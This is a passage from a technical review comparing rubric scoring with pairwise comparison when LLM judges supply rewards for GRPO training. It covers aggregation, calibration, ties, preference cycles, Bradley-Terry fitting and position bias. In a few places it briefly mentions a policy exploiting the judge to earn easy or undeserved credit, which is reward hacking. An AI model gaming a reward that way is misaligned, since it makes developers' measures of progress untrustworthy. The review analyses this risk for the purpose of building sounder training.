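Both columns give the same advantages in GRPO, because multiplying the second by 8/12 and adding 4/12 gives the first. GRPO is therefore unaffected by the first column's seemingly generous scores, such as 0.33 for a note that has nothing useful in it but makes no threat. The advantages differ only when negative scores are set to zero. The last two notes then get the same reward, so a threat doesn't lower the reward of a note that has earned no points.

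The wording of a rubric item that describes a fault has to match the sign of its weight. To generate medical rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues used a prompt that specifies negative weights for faults, in items beginning "Does not mention" or "Recommends". For the reward, they describe rewording faults as things to achieve, such as avoiding misinformation, with a positive weight of 0.9. If an item such as "does not mention the risks" had a positive weight, the policy would earn credit for leaving the risks out.

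With yes-or-no marks, a missed criterion lowers the reward by exactly its share of the total weight, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) sets out. In the example, leaving out the time lowers the reward by 3/12, or 0.25. This isn't true when the marks are probabilities. Suppose two criteria have equal weight, and the judge gives the first 0.95 when a response meets it and 0.05 when it doesn't, but gives the second 0.60 and 0.40. The judge is right about both, but meeting the first adds four and a half times as much to the reward as meeting the second. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies this problem and reduces it by transforming the marks before adding them up.

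A weighted sum also lets a response make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. With the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*, meeting an important criterion (0.7) and an optional one (0.3) offsets missing an essential one (1.0). Yet the prompt for writing those rubrics describes an essential criterion as one that makes the response invalid if it is missed. Some developers therefore combine the marks differently. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than a minimum number of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it.

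The method of combining verdicts into a score may not matter much when grading finished responses. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only the weights and how the verdicts were added up, and found no consistent improvement. Training is a harder test because the policy can change its responses to earn the easiest points.

### Who does the adding up

Combining the verdicts with a formula, as described so far, is what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the method behind RaR-Implicit, the judge weighs the items itself and returns a single rating. Each item has a label such as "essential" or "optional", so nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can treat a missed essential item as disqualifying. But the rating doesn't show which items the response missed, so the judge's errors are harder to find.

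Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall from implicit aggregation and described fixed weighted sums as potentially "brittle". *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* later found a much larger effect in medical consultations, using a 4-billion-parameter policy. Training on a weighted sum lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 26.0 on physicians' criteria that were not part of the reward. Having the judge give each response one overall score against the same list recovered nearly 40% of that loss. Both papers scored responses one at a time under both methods, so their results are evidence about splitting a judgment into separate verdicts but not about comparing responses.

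### The training runs in *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO for 300 steps and 16 rollouts per prompt. They had about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. Their simplest baseline, Direct-Likert, asked the judge to rate each response from 1 to 10 without any criteria. Implicit aggregation achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench is scored with rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on them, so GPQA-Diamond is the more independent check.

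They also tried using the same four general criteria, such as correctness and concision, for every prompt. This did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Kundu and colleagues had more mixed results with general and specific principles, but neither experiment tested both kinds of wording in both the comparison and rubric formats.

A second set of runs, trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, shows more clearly where the improvement came from.

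| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

In every row, the judge gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The differences between rows therefore come from what the judge was given to read, and the largest is between no guidance and some guidance. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric was significantly better than the reference answer, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points.

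Gaps of a point or two are hard to interpret in these results, because what appears to be the same setup scored 35.9% in the table above and 37.2% when the researchers tested different versions of the rubric. In that test, keeping only the essential items lowered the full rubric's score of 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and removing the labels that mark an item's importance raised the score to 38.8%. The researchers suggest that the pitfalls a model writes may not be useful because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a response will contain. It is less clear why the importance labels didn't help.

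The researchers also claim that rubrics make the result depend less on the choice of judge. They trained policies with four different judges, and those trained with rubrics scored between 25.0% and 27.9%, compared with 22.0% to 25.4% for those trained with unguided ratings. The rubric scores span 2.9 points and the unguided scores 3.4, which only weakly supports the claim. Rubrics raised the score most with the smallest judge, by 4.7 points, but by only 0.1 with a judge twice that size.

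None of these policies learned from comparisons between rollouts. Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as an alternative to preference models, which they say tend to pick up superficial features such as length. They cite earlier work for this claim and didn't train a policy with a preference model. Their baselines show that a rubric is better than an unguided rating. To test whether scoring is better than comparing, they would have needed a run in which the same judge used the same rubric to choose between two rollouts.

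Their test of the judge has a similar gap, even though it used pairs. They took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved and had o3 write a slightly worse version of each. Judges of every size more often rated the approved answer above the worse one when they had the rubric, and small judges improved most. But each judge rated the two answers separately, so the test doesn't show how often it would have picked the better one if it had seen them together.

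## What each kind of judgment can tell the training algorithm

With either format, GRPO receives one number for each rollout. The formats differ in how much information the judge's answers contain before a formula reduces them to that number, and in which errors end up in it.

### From marks to preferences, and back

If a judge marks two responses on the same criteria, the weighted totals show which response scored higher, but knowing only which one scored higher doesn't reveal the marks. Suppose a rubric has four yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. Two responses can receive 256 combinations of marks, and response A has the higher total in 93 of them. Even if the judge followed the rubric perfectly, a verdict of "A" could have come from any of those 93.

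Preference data usually record only which response people preferred, which makes it hard to train a rubric judge on them. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) had their judge mark each response several times. They rewarded a set of marks for the preferred response if its total was above the rejected response's average total, and a set for the rejected response if its total was below the preferred response's average. Two wrong marks that offset each other earn the same reward as two right ones, so a judge trained this way could order responses well and still mark individual criteria wrongly.

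Much of the detail in the marks doesn't reach the policy either, because in a weighted sum a high mark on one criterion can make up for a low mark on another. Some developers preserve more of the detail by normalising each criterion's rewards separately before adding them. Either way, the marks show the developer which criteria the policy keeps missing.

A comparison can pick up differences that no rubric criterion covers, such as the kind word about Marta's dog. A holistic score could also reflect the kind word, so this advantage comes partly from giving one overall verdict. But only a comparison shows the judge both responses, which may make it notice a missing detail or something irrelevant. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant changes of style swayed comparisons more often than scores.

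### Scores that aren't comparable across prompts

Yang and colleagues argue for comparisons partly because absolute scores are hard to calibrate. A judge has to place long answers to very different questions on one scale, so a 0.7 for one prompt may not mean the same quality as a 0.7 for another prompt, or a 0.7 later in training. This is probably true, but it does little harm under GRPO, which uses only the differences within a group. Suppose the judge's score for rollout i is

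$$r_i = a + b\,q_i + e_i$$

where qᵢ is the rollout's true quality, a is the judge's generosity on this prompt, b is a positive number for how widely it spreads its scores, and eᵢ is its error on this rollout. Subtracting the group's mean, marked with a bar, gives

$$r_i - \bar r = b\,(q_i - \bar q) + (e_i - \bar e)$$

The generosity term a cancels, so the judge can score medical questions harshly and letters leniently without affecting the update. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall scale of the scores. How accurate the update is then depends on the size of the judge's errors relative to the differences in quality, counting only errors that vary from one rollout to the next.

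Calibration matters more in other parts of a training system. If the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, b does not cancel out, and prompts on which the judge's scores vary widely have a larger effect on the policy. A developer who adds the judge's score to another reward, such as Yang and colleagues' reward for correct formatting, needs to keep the two on compatible scales.

Comparisons don't solve the calibration problem if a preference model turns them into scores. The usual loss for a preference model depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does nothing to make scores comparable across prompts.

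In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges rate summaries from 1 to 5, then calculated how wide a range around each score had to be to contain the human rating at least 90% of the time. For relevance, the range covered about three of the five possible scores on average. For fluency and factual consistency, it covered nearly all five, so those scores are little help in predicting how a person would rate a given summary. But the test doesn't separate errors shared by all the summaries from errors that change their order. A judge that rated every summary one point too low would also need a wider range, even though that error would do no harm under GRPO.

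Yang and colleagues also object that separate scores often don't distinguish between rollouts for the same prompt. This objection is stronger because subtracting the mean doesn't fix the problem.

### Ties and noise

Suppose a rubric has five criteria of equal weight and the policy writes four rollouts. Three meet four criteria and one meets three, so the rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, which gives advantages of +0.58 for the first three rollouts and −1.73 for the fourth. The rewards and advantages would be the same if all four rollouts met four criteria but the judge wrongly marked one of them as failing a criterion it met.

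If the judge instead compares every pair of the four responses and its verdicts form a full ranking, the win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Using these as rewards gives the same four advantages whether the ranking is correct or the responses are equally good and the ranking is arbitrary.

| Judgment | True situation | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on five criteria | One rollout is worse | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
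| Marks on five criteria | All equal, one wrong mark | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Comparison of every pair | The ranking is right | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Comparison of every pair | All equal, the ranking is noise | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

Even a good judge will often make a mistake somewhere in a group of rollouts. Marking four rollouts on five criteria takes 20 marks. If each mark has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 64% of groups will contain at least one error.

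If a judge compares each pair of responses once and must always pick a winner, an even number of equally good responses can't all get the same reward, and the differences are noise. With four responses, for example, there are six comparisons, and six wins can't be divided equally among four responses. A rubric judge that scores equally good responses correctly gives them equal rewards, so all the advantages are zero.

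Letting the judge declare a tie should help, but judges seldom do. Tripathi and colleagues tested four open models on pairs of responses that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. Told to consider only the formatting, the judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of comparisons. When they scored the responses instead, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases.

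Identical scores were correct in that test, but they lose information when responses differ in quality. Five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only six totals, so at least two rollouts in a group of eight must tie. Ratings on a short scale have a similar problem. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' ratings from 1 to 5 conflicted with the same judges' comparisons on 23% to 37% of pairs, including pairs where the ratings tied but the judge preferred one response when comparing them.

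A judge's scores and comparisons agree less often when the responses are similar, as rollouts usually are. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave judges six answers to each question. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed 78% of the time. When all six answers came from one model, the two formats agreed about 42% of the time, though disagreement alone doesn't show which format was wrong.

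Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, can reduce ties. Suppose the judge gives note A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and note B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. Wang and colleagues prove that whole-number scores can hide differences like this one. Using averages and a finer scale reduced the conflict between their Llama-3.1-70B judge's scores and comparisons from 23% to 15%. Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to each criterion by subtracting the judge's probability of "false" from its probability of "true".

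Finer scores help only if the extra detail reflects quality, because GRPO gives a tiny gap between scores as much weight as a large one. If four equally good rollouts score 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, GRPO will favor the first over the last unless the scores are rounded to one decimal place, which makes them equal. Averaging repeated judgments makes the errors smaller, but if the rollouts are equally good, the remaining errors still determine the advantages.

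When the responses do differ, averaging can help a lot. Jiang and colleagues analyse a judge whose scoring errors are normally distributed. If the true gap between two responses equals the standard deviation of those errors, scoring each response once ranks them correctly 76% of the time. Averaging four independent scores for each would raise this to 92%. Scoring two responses separately introduces two errors and comparing them directly introduces only one, but that error is not necessarily smaller than the two scoring errors combined.

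Wrong marks also matter less when responses differ widely in quality. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewers who checked GPT-4o's marks by hand agreed with 91% of them, weighted by importance, and with 96% of the preferences implied by the totals. The researchers deliberately included very good and very bad responses, so agreement on preferences would probably be lower for a typical group of rollouts.

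A ranking also discards the size of the differences. If four rollouts deserve 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.20, accurate scores give advantages of +0.61, +0.58, +0.55 and −1.73. Win rates give the third rollout an advantage of −0.45, so the update discourages a response that is almost as good as the best one.

Random errors slow learning, but they partly cancel over a long run because they push the policy in different directions on different prompts. Consistent errors, such as a preference for longer responses, add up. A format with more random error could therefore be the better choice if its consistent errors are smaller.

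### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose a judge prefers note A to note B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences are intransitive, so no ranking can agree with all of them. If each note receives just one score, the scores can't form a cycle, because numbers always have an order.

A cycle doesn't have to involve a mistake. Suppose three notes rank as follows on three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
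|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request | A | B | C |
| Courtesy | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A judge that picks whichever note is better on more criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the judge instead gave each note 2, 1 or 0 points per criterion, every note would total 3 points.

Judges also contradict themselves by changing their standards from one pair to the next. Feng and colleagues tested this by having a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. This reduced their measure of contradictions across the six answers by only 11%. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that position bias was another cause, although GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even when the order of the responses didn't affect its preferences.

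A judge that guesses at random will produce a cycle in 25% of groups of three responses, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. The rates below come from different responses and slightly different definitions, so they aren't a reliable way to rank the judges.

| Study | Judge | Intransitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | 10.8% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3 70B | 7.6% |
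| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four judges, on coherence | 0.8–4.1% |

When Tripathi and colleagues looked only at instruction following, the rates for the two Llama models fell to 8.5% and 6.0%. In Xu and colleagues' test, GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4.0% for responses from three models of clearly different ability and 8.5% for responses from three models of similar ability. Rollouts from one policy are more like responses from models of similar ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to that of random guessing, regardless of which models' responses it compared.

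A low rate of cycles can still affect many prompts. Gupta and Kumar's judges compared eight summaries of each document, which form 56 groups of three, so a 2% rate averages about one cycle per document. When they judged coherence, 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge. For one document, one judge's verdicts formed cycles in 30% of the groups. Eight rollouts of a prompt also form 56 groups of three, and sixteen form 560.

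Ties allow another kind of contradiction, in which a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. Most of the contradictions Wang and colleagues found were of this kind. With GPT-4o as the judge, 11.7% of sets of four responses contained a contradiction of either kind. This fell to 2.8% when they added up the judge's probabilities from both orders instead of recording a tie whenever the two verdicts differed.

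These judges are fairly old. Feng and colleagues tested some newer ones on six answers from the same model, comparing all 15 pairs in both orders. Making the 30 verdicts fit a single ranking, with ties allowed, would require changing at least 4.1 of them on average for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat. Most of those changes are needed because the judge gave inconsistent verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Gemini-2.5-Pro did this on an average of 3.75 of the 15 pairs, each of which needs at least one change. Cycles among the consistent verdicts therefore explain little of the total.

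### What a cycle does to win rates

If a group consists of three rollouts that form a cycle, each wins one of its two comparisons, so all three win rates are 0.5 and all the advantages are zero. The effect is less obvious in a larger group, such as one with four rollouts where the verdicts fit the ranking A, B, C, D, except that the judge prefers D to A.

| Rollout | Win rate without the cycle | Advantage | Win rate with the cycle | Advantage |
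|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.34 | 0.67 | +1.00 |
| B | 0.67 | +0.45 | 0.67 | +1.00 |
| C | 0.33 | −0.45 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 0.33 | −1.00 |

One odd verdict more than doubles how strongly the update pushes B and C, although none of the verdicts on them changed. But the better two rollouts still have higher win rates than the other two, because each win rate combines three verdicts.

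Comparing every rollout with a single anchor doesn't offer this protection. In the cycle of three notes, C comes first if A is the anchor, A comes first if B is the anchor, and B comes first if C is the anchor. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem when they ranked 20 language models by win rate against one fixed opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank across all choices of opponent.

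### The Bradley-Terry model

Instead of using win rates directly, a developer can fit a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts. This model gives each response one number, its strength s, and assumes that the probability of response i beating response j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. The usual loss for training a preference model comes from the same formula.

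The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all responses lie on one scale, so the gaps between them add up. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1 in each case. The odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the judge gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts 0.68 for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual figure was 0.72.

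The model can't represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair. A preference model that fitted such labels as well as possible would give the policy a consistent reward by scoring the three responses equally, but the developer couldn't tell from the scores that the judge's preferences were inconsistent.

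When every pair of rollouts is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry strengths rank the rollouts in the same order as win rates, because the best-fitting model predicts as many wins for each rollout as that rollout actually had. In Gupta and Kumar's test, the two methods agreed equally well with human rankings, and more elaborate methods that repair cycles did no better overall.

The Bradley-Terry model is more useful when rollouts are compared with different opponents, because it gives more credit for beating a strong one. In small groups, a rollout may win every comparison. Raising its estimated strength then always improves the fit, so the developer has to limit the estimate.

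### Why win rates can't show progress

If the judge compares every rollout in a group with every other, the group's average win rate is always 0.5, because each comparison produces one win and one loss, or half a win each for a tie. The average stays at 0.5 even when the policy improves a lot, since all the rollouts improve together. A developer who trains on win rates therefore needs a separate test to find out whether training is working.

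A developer can also compare new rollouts with responses saved earlier in training. This win rate can rise, but it depends on which responses the developer saved, and it stops being informative once the policy wins almost every time. Comparing several saved versions of the policy with each other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model would avoid relying on one opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked different language models this way. After a correction for length, their ranking had a 96.4% correlation with one based on human votes, compared with 95.0% when using a single fixed opponent.

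The average rubric score is easier to monitor because it can rise as the policy improves, provided the rubrics and the judge stay the same. But it will also rise if the policy learns to earn undeserved credit.

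## Experiments on the order in which things are shown to the judge

Experimenters test a judge for position bias by showing it the same two responses in both orders and counting how often it picks the same position both times, which flips its verdict from one response to the other.

### How often verdicts flip

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported strong position bias in every judge it tested, and most of them favoured the first response. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran the swap test on 15 judges, using the MT-Bench conversations and a set of software development tasks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the same verdict on 82% of pairs, and Claude 3 Haiku on 57%. Tossing a coin each time would give 50%. On the software tasks, Haiku was consistent on only 23% of pairs.

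These flips weren't random, since the best judges gave the same answer more than 95% of the time when Shi and colleagues repeated identical prompts. The direction of the bias also changed with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly favoured either position on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second on the software tasks, so a developer can't measure a judge's bias on one task and apply the same correction to every other task.

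Some newer judges do much better. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure can miss flips, because flips towards the first position cancel out flips towards the second, so they also counted flips for 16 of the judges. The median judge flipped on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder test in which one answer is objectively correct. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so these figures may not apply when the same judges reason first.

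Position bias can depend as much on the task as on the judge. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of JudgeBench pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 78.7% for the same judge on one set of long texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured one position by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a strong bias when the model compared news summaries. It chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and in 794 of those it chose the second.

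Order still affects verdicts when judges compare responses on one criterion at a time. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared responses containing advertisements on each of six rubric dimensions. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the order of the responses was swapped. Even for the most consistent judge, the rate was 24.4%.

### Why close pairs flip more often

Suppose a judge scores two notes on quality, then adds a fixed bonus to whichever is shown first. If it rates note A 2 points better and the bonus is 1 point, A leads by 3 when shown first and by 1 when shown second, so it wins both times. If it rates A only half a point better, A leads by 1.5 when shown first but trails by 0.5 when shown second. Swapping the order changes the verdict whenever the quality gap is smaller than the bonus.

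Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when the quality gap was larger, but their measure of the gap partly guarantees this result. They calculated it from the judge's own win rates and counted each flip as a tie, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. A judge that flips on half of its pairs can't give any response a win rate above 75%.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) avoided this problem by using human ratings to measure the gap. They took 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades, and had six judges compare them in both orders. The table shows how often each judge kept its verdict when the order was reversed, for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and the quarter with the largest.

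| Judge | Readability, closest pairs | Readability, farthest pairs | Essays, closest pairs | Essays, farthest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 65% | 94% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 95% |

Every judge was more consistent on the pairs that were farthest apart. The direction of the bias also changed between tasks. When swapping the order flipped GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on readability and the second 97% of the time on essays.

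Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm if the aim is to rank many texts, because mixing up two near neighbours hardly changes the ranking. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of all readability pairs, yet its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78% of pairs, and its ranking correlated at 0.69.

This is less reassuring for training, because many pairs of rollouts are close and GRPO can turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and as developers use judges to compare systems of similar ability.

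### Three ways to correct for the order of two responses

Suppose a judge gives note A a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. A developer who always puts A first will record a clear preference for A, although much of that preference comes from the order.

One remedy is to average the two probabilities, much as Wang and colleagues did, which gives A a label of 0.55. Averaging removes the bias if the judge favours the position equally in both orders, and it keeps any remaining preference. But if the judge is nearly certain both times, say 99% for A when it comes first and 2% when it comes second, the average is 0.505, which is almost a tie. This is likely when the judge reasons before answering, since its probabilities then tend to be close to 0 or 1.

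A developer who sees only the letter the judge outputs can count a verdict that flips when the order is swapped as a tie, and give each response half a win. Judges seldom declare ties when asked, so flips are a useful sign that two responses are close. However, this discards small but real differences between responses. If every comparison in a group flips, every rollout has a win rate of 0.5 and the prompt gives the policy no training signal.

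Counting flips as ties also changes which contradictions remain. The cycle rate was 0.0% for every judge Brocai and Becker tested, but 4% to 29% of groups of three texts contained the other kind of contradiction, with two ties and one preference. That can be reasonable, since two differences that are each too small for the judge to detect may add up to one it can detect.

The remedy for position bias that needs the fewest judge calls is to choose the order at random and ask only once. Averaged over many comparisons, this gives the same result as asking in both orders, but each verdict is noisier. In the draft paper *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) argues that position bias doesn't change the average direction of the update as long as the order is independent of what the policy does. The proof assumes that the bias is independent of the quality of the responses, and it doesn't cover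 GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Yu also trained policies to land a simulated spacecraft, using comparisons generated by a program. Position bias that made about 25% of the comparisons wrong lowered the final score from 262 to 250, while independent errors at the same rate lowered it to 70. The task involved no language model, so this is only weak evidence about training one.

| Method | Label for note A | Effect on position bias | Calls per pair |
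|---|---|---|---|
| Always put A first | 0.70 | Leaves it in place | 1 |
| Average both orders | 0.55 | Cancels it if it is equal in both orders | 2 |
| Count a flip as a tie | 0.50 | Turns it into ties on close pairs | 2 |
| Choose the order at random | 0.70 or 0.40 | Turns it into noise | 1 |

Random order works only if each kind of response can appear in either position. If the judge always sees a saved response first and a new rollout second, the bias always favours one of them. When the judge compares each rollout with an anchor, a fixed order gives every rollout the same handicap, but it can still hide differences between rollouts. If the judge favours the first position and the anchor always comes first, rollouts slightly better than the anchor lose along with those that are worse.

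Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't correct a judge's bias towards one position. Of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested this way, Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts, with a reliability score of 0.992 out of 1, but it was also the most biased. Judging every pair of eight rollouts in both orders takes 56 calls instead of 28.

### Order effects when the judge sees one response

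Scoring one response at a time removes the order of responses, but the judge's prompt may still contain a list. A rubric might describe what deserves each score from 1 to 5 and ask the judge to choose. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat this as a multiple-choice question and test whether the place of an option affects how often the judge chooses it. (They are a different team from the Xu and colleagues who studied cycles.)

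They tested six open models on 2,816 items from four datasets: two of chatbot conversations, one of stories and one of news summaries. A judge may often choose the last option simply because many responses deserve a 5. To separate the score from its position, the researchers had each model judge every item under ten orders of the five options. Five orders were rotations, such as 1-2-3-4-5 and 2-3-4-5-1, and the other five were rotations of the reversed list. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that ignored position would choose each position 20% of the time.

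The table shows how often the judges chose the first and last positions when scoring news summaries. The last column is for a version with only two options, where an unbiased judge would choose each position 50% of the time. It shows the share of choices that went to the favoured position, calculated from the researchers' measure of bias averaged over all four datasets.

| Judge | First of five options | Last of five options | Favoured position of two |
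|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 59% |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, Gemma-3-27B strongly favoured the last, and GPT-OSS-120B was nearly neutral. Since all the judges had the same prompts, the direction of the bias depends on the model. Neither adding nor removing options reliably reduced the bias, which for five of the six judges was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine.

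Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, and asking it to reason step by step reduced the bias by only 8%. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it most, by about a third. Increasing the reasoning effort in the GPT-OSS models didn't remove the bias, and neither did changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

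### Whether option order changes the ranking

If a rubric always lists the highest score last, a judge that favours the last option will score every rollout too high. Under GRPO, this matters only if the order also changes the differences between the responses' scores.

Xu and colleagues tested this on prompts with four candidate responses each. They ranked the candidates by their average score over the ten balanced orders, and again by their average score over ten judgments in the usual order. The top candidate differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. GPT-OSS-20B produced both the lowest figure, on one set of conversations, and the highest, on the news summaries.

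Position bias can't explain all of these changes. GPT-OSS-120B was the least biased judge, yet it changed its top candidate more often than the most biased judge, Gemma-3-27B, on all three datasets. The researchers attribute this to variation in the scores of individual items. Ties probably contribute too. The judges ran at temperature 0, so repeating one order gives nearly the same whole-number score each time, and candidates often tie. Averaging over different orders produces fractions that break those ties. The 15% to 41% range therefore shows how easily the top candidate changes, but it overstates the effect of position bias alone.

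Averaging over ten balanced orders, rather than over ten judgments in the usual order, significantly improved the correlation with human ratings in eight of twelve combinations of judge and dataset, and never significantly reduced it. Ten random orders worked about as well. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, so most of the benefit comes from varying the order.

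### The order of the criteria

When a prompt asks the judge to score several criteria at once, their order can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues varied the order of six criteria for stories and four for summaries, keeping the scale for each criterion fixed. They ran one test for each judge on each criterion, and in 58 of the 60 tests the criterion's score depended significantly on its position in the list. On the five-point scale, the average gap between a criterion's scores in its highest- and lowest-scoring positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points across judges and datasets. The largest gap was 0.80 points.

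Qwen3.5-9B scored a story's engagement 0.77 points higher, on average, when that criterion came first than when it came fourth. Shuffling the criteria for each rollout could therefore make the reward worse if each rollout is judged only once, because two equally engaging stories could get different rewards just from the order of their criteria. Using the same order for the whole group lets any shared shift cancel. A developer who can run several judgments per rollout can average over a few orders, using the same ones for the whole group.

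Some of the error may remain even when every response is scored with the criteria in the same order. Averaging over different criterion orders significantly improved agreement with human ratings in six of twelve combinations of judge and dataset. Adding the same amount to every score can't change a correlation, so either the usual order affected some responses differently from others, or the averages reflected finer differences than whole-number scores could.

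### Whether yes-or-no criteria avoid these effects

Judging each criterion in a separate call removes the effect of criterion order, because each prompt contains only one criterion, but the effect of option order remains. The bias in the two-option test was small for the GPT-OSS models, but Gemma-3-27B chose its favoured position 59% of the time.

That test may exaggerate the problem for a checklist. Xu and colleagues made their two-option scales by keeping evenly spaced descriptions from the original rubrics, so a middling response might fit neither option well. A checklist criterion such as "has at most 25 words" usually has a clear answer. With a vaguer criterion, such as "stays courteous", a preference for "yes" or for the first option can affect the judge's answer more. If the judge gives all the borderline rollouts credit because of that preference, the reward no longer distinguishes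 between them.

None of these studies varied the order in both formats with the same judge and responses. A flip rate for pairs also measures something different from a change in the top-ranked candidate, so the figures can't show which format is more stable. Xu and colleagues did not test the newest closed models or train a policy on the scores.

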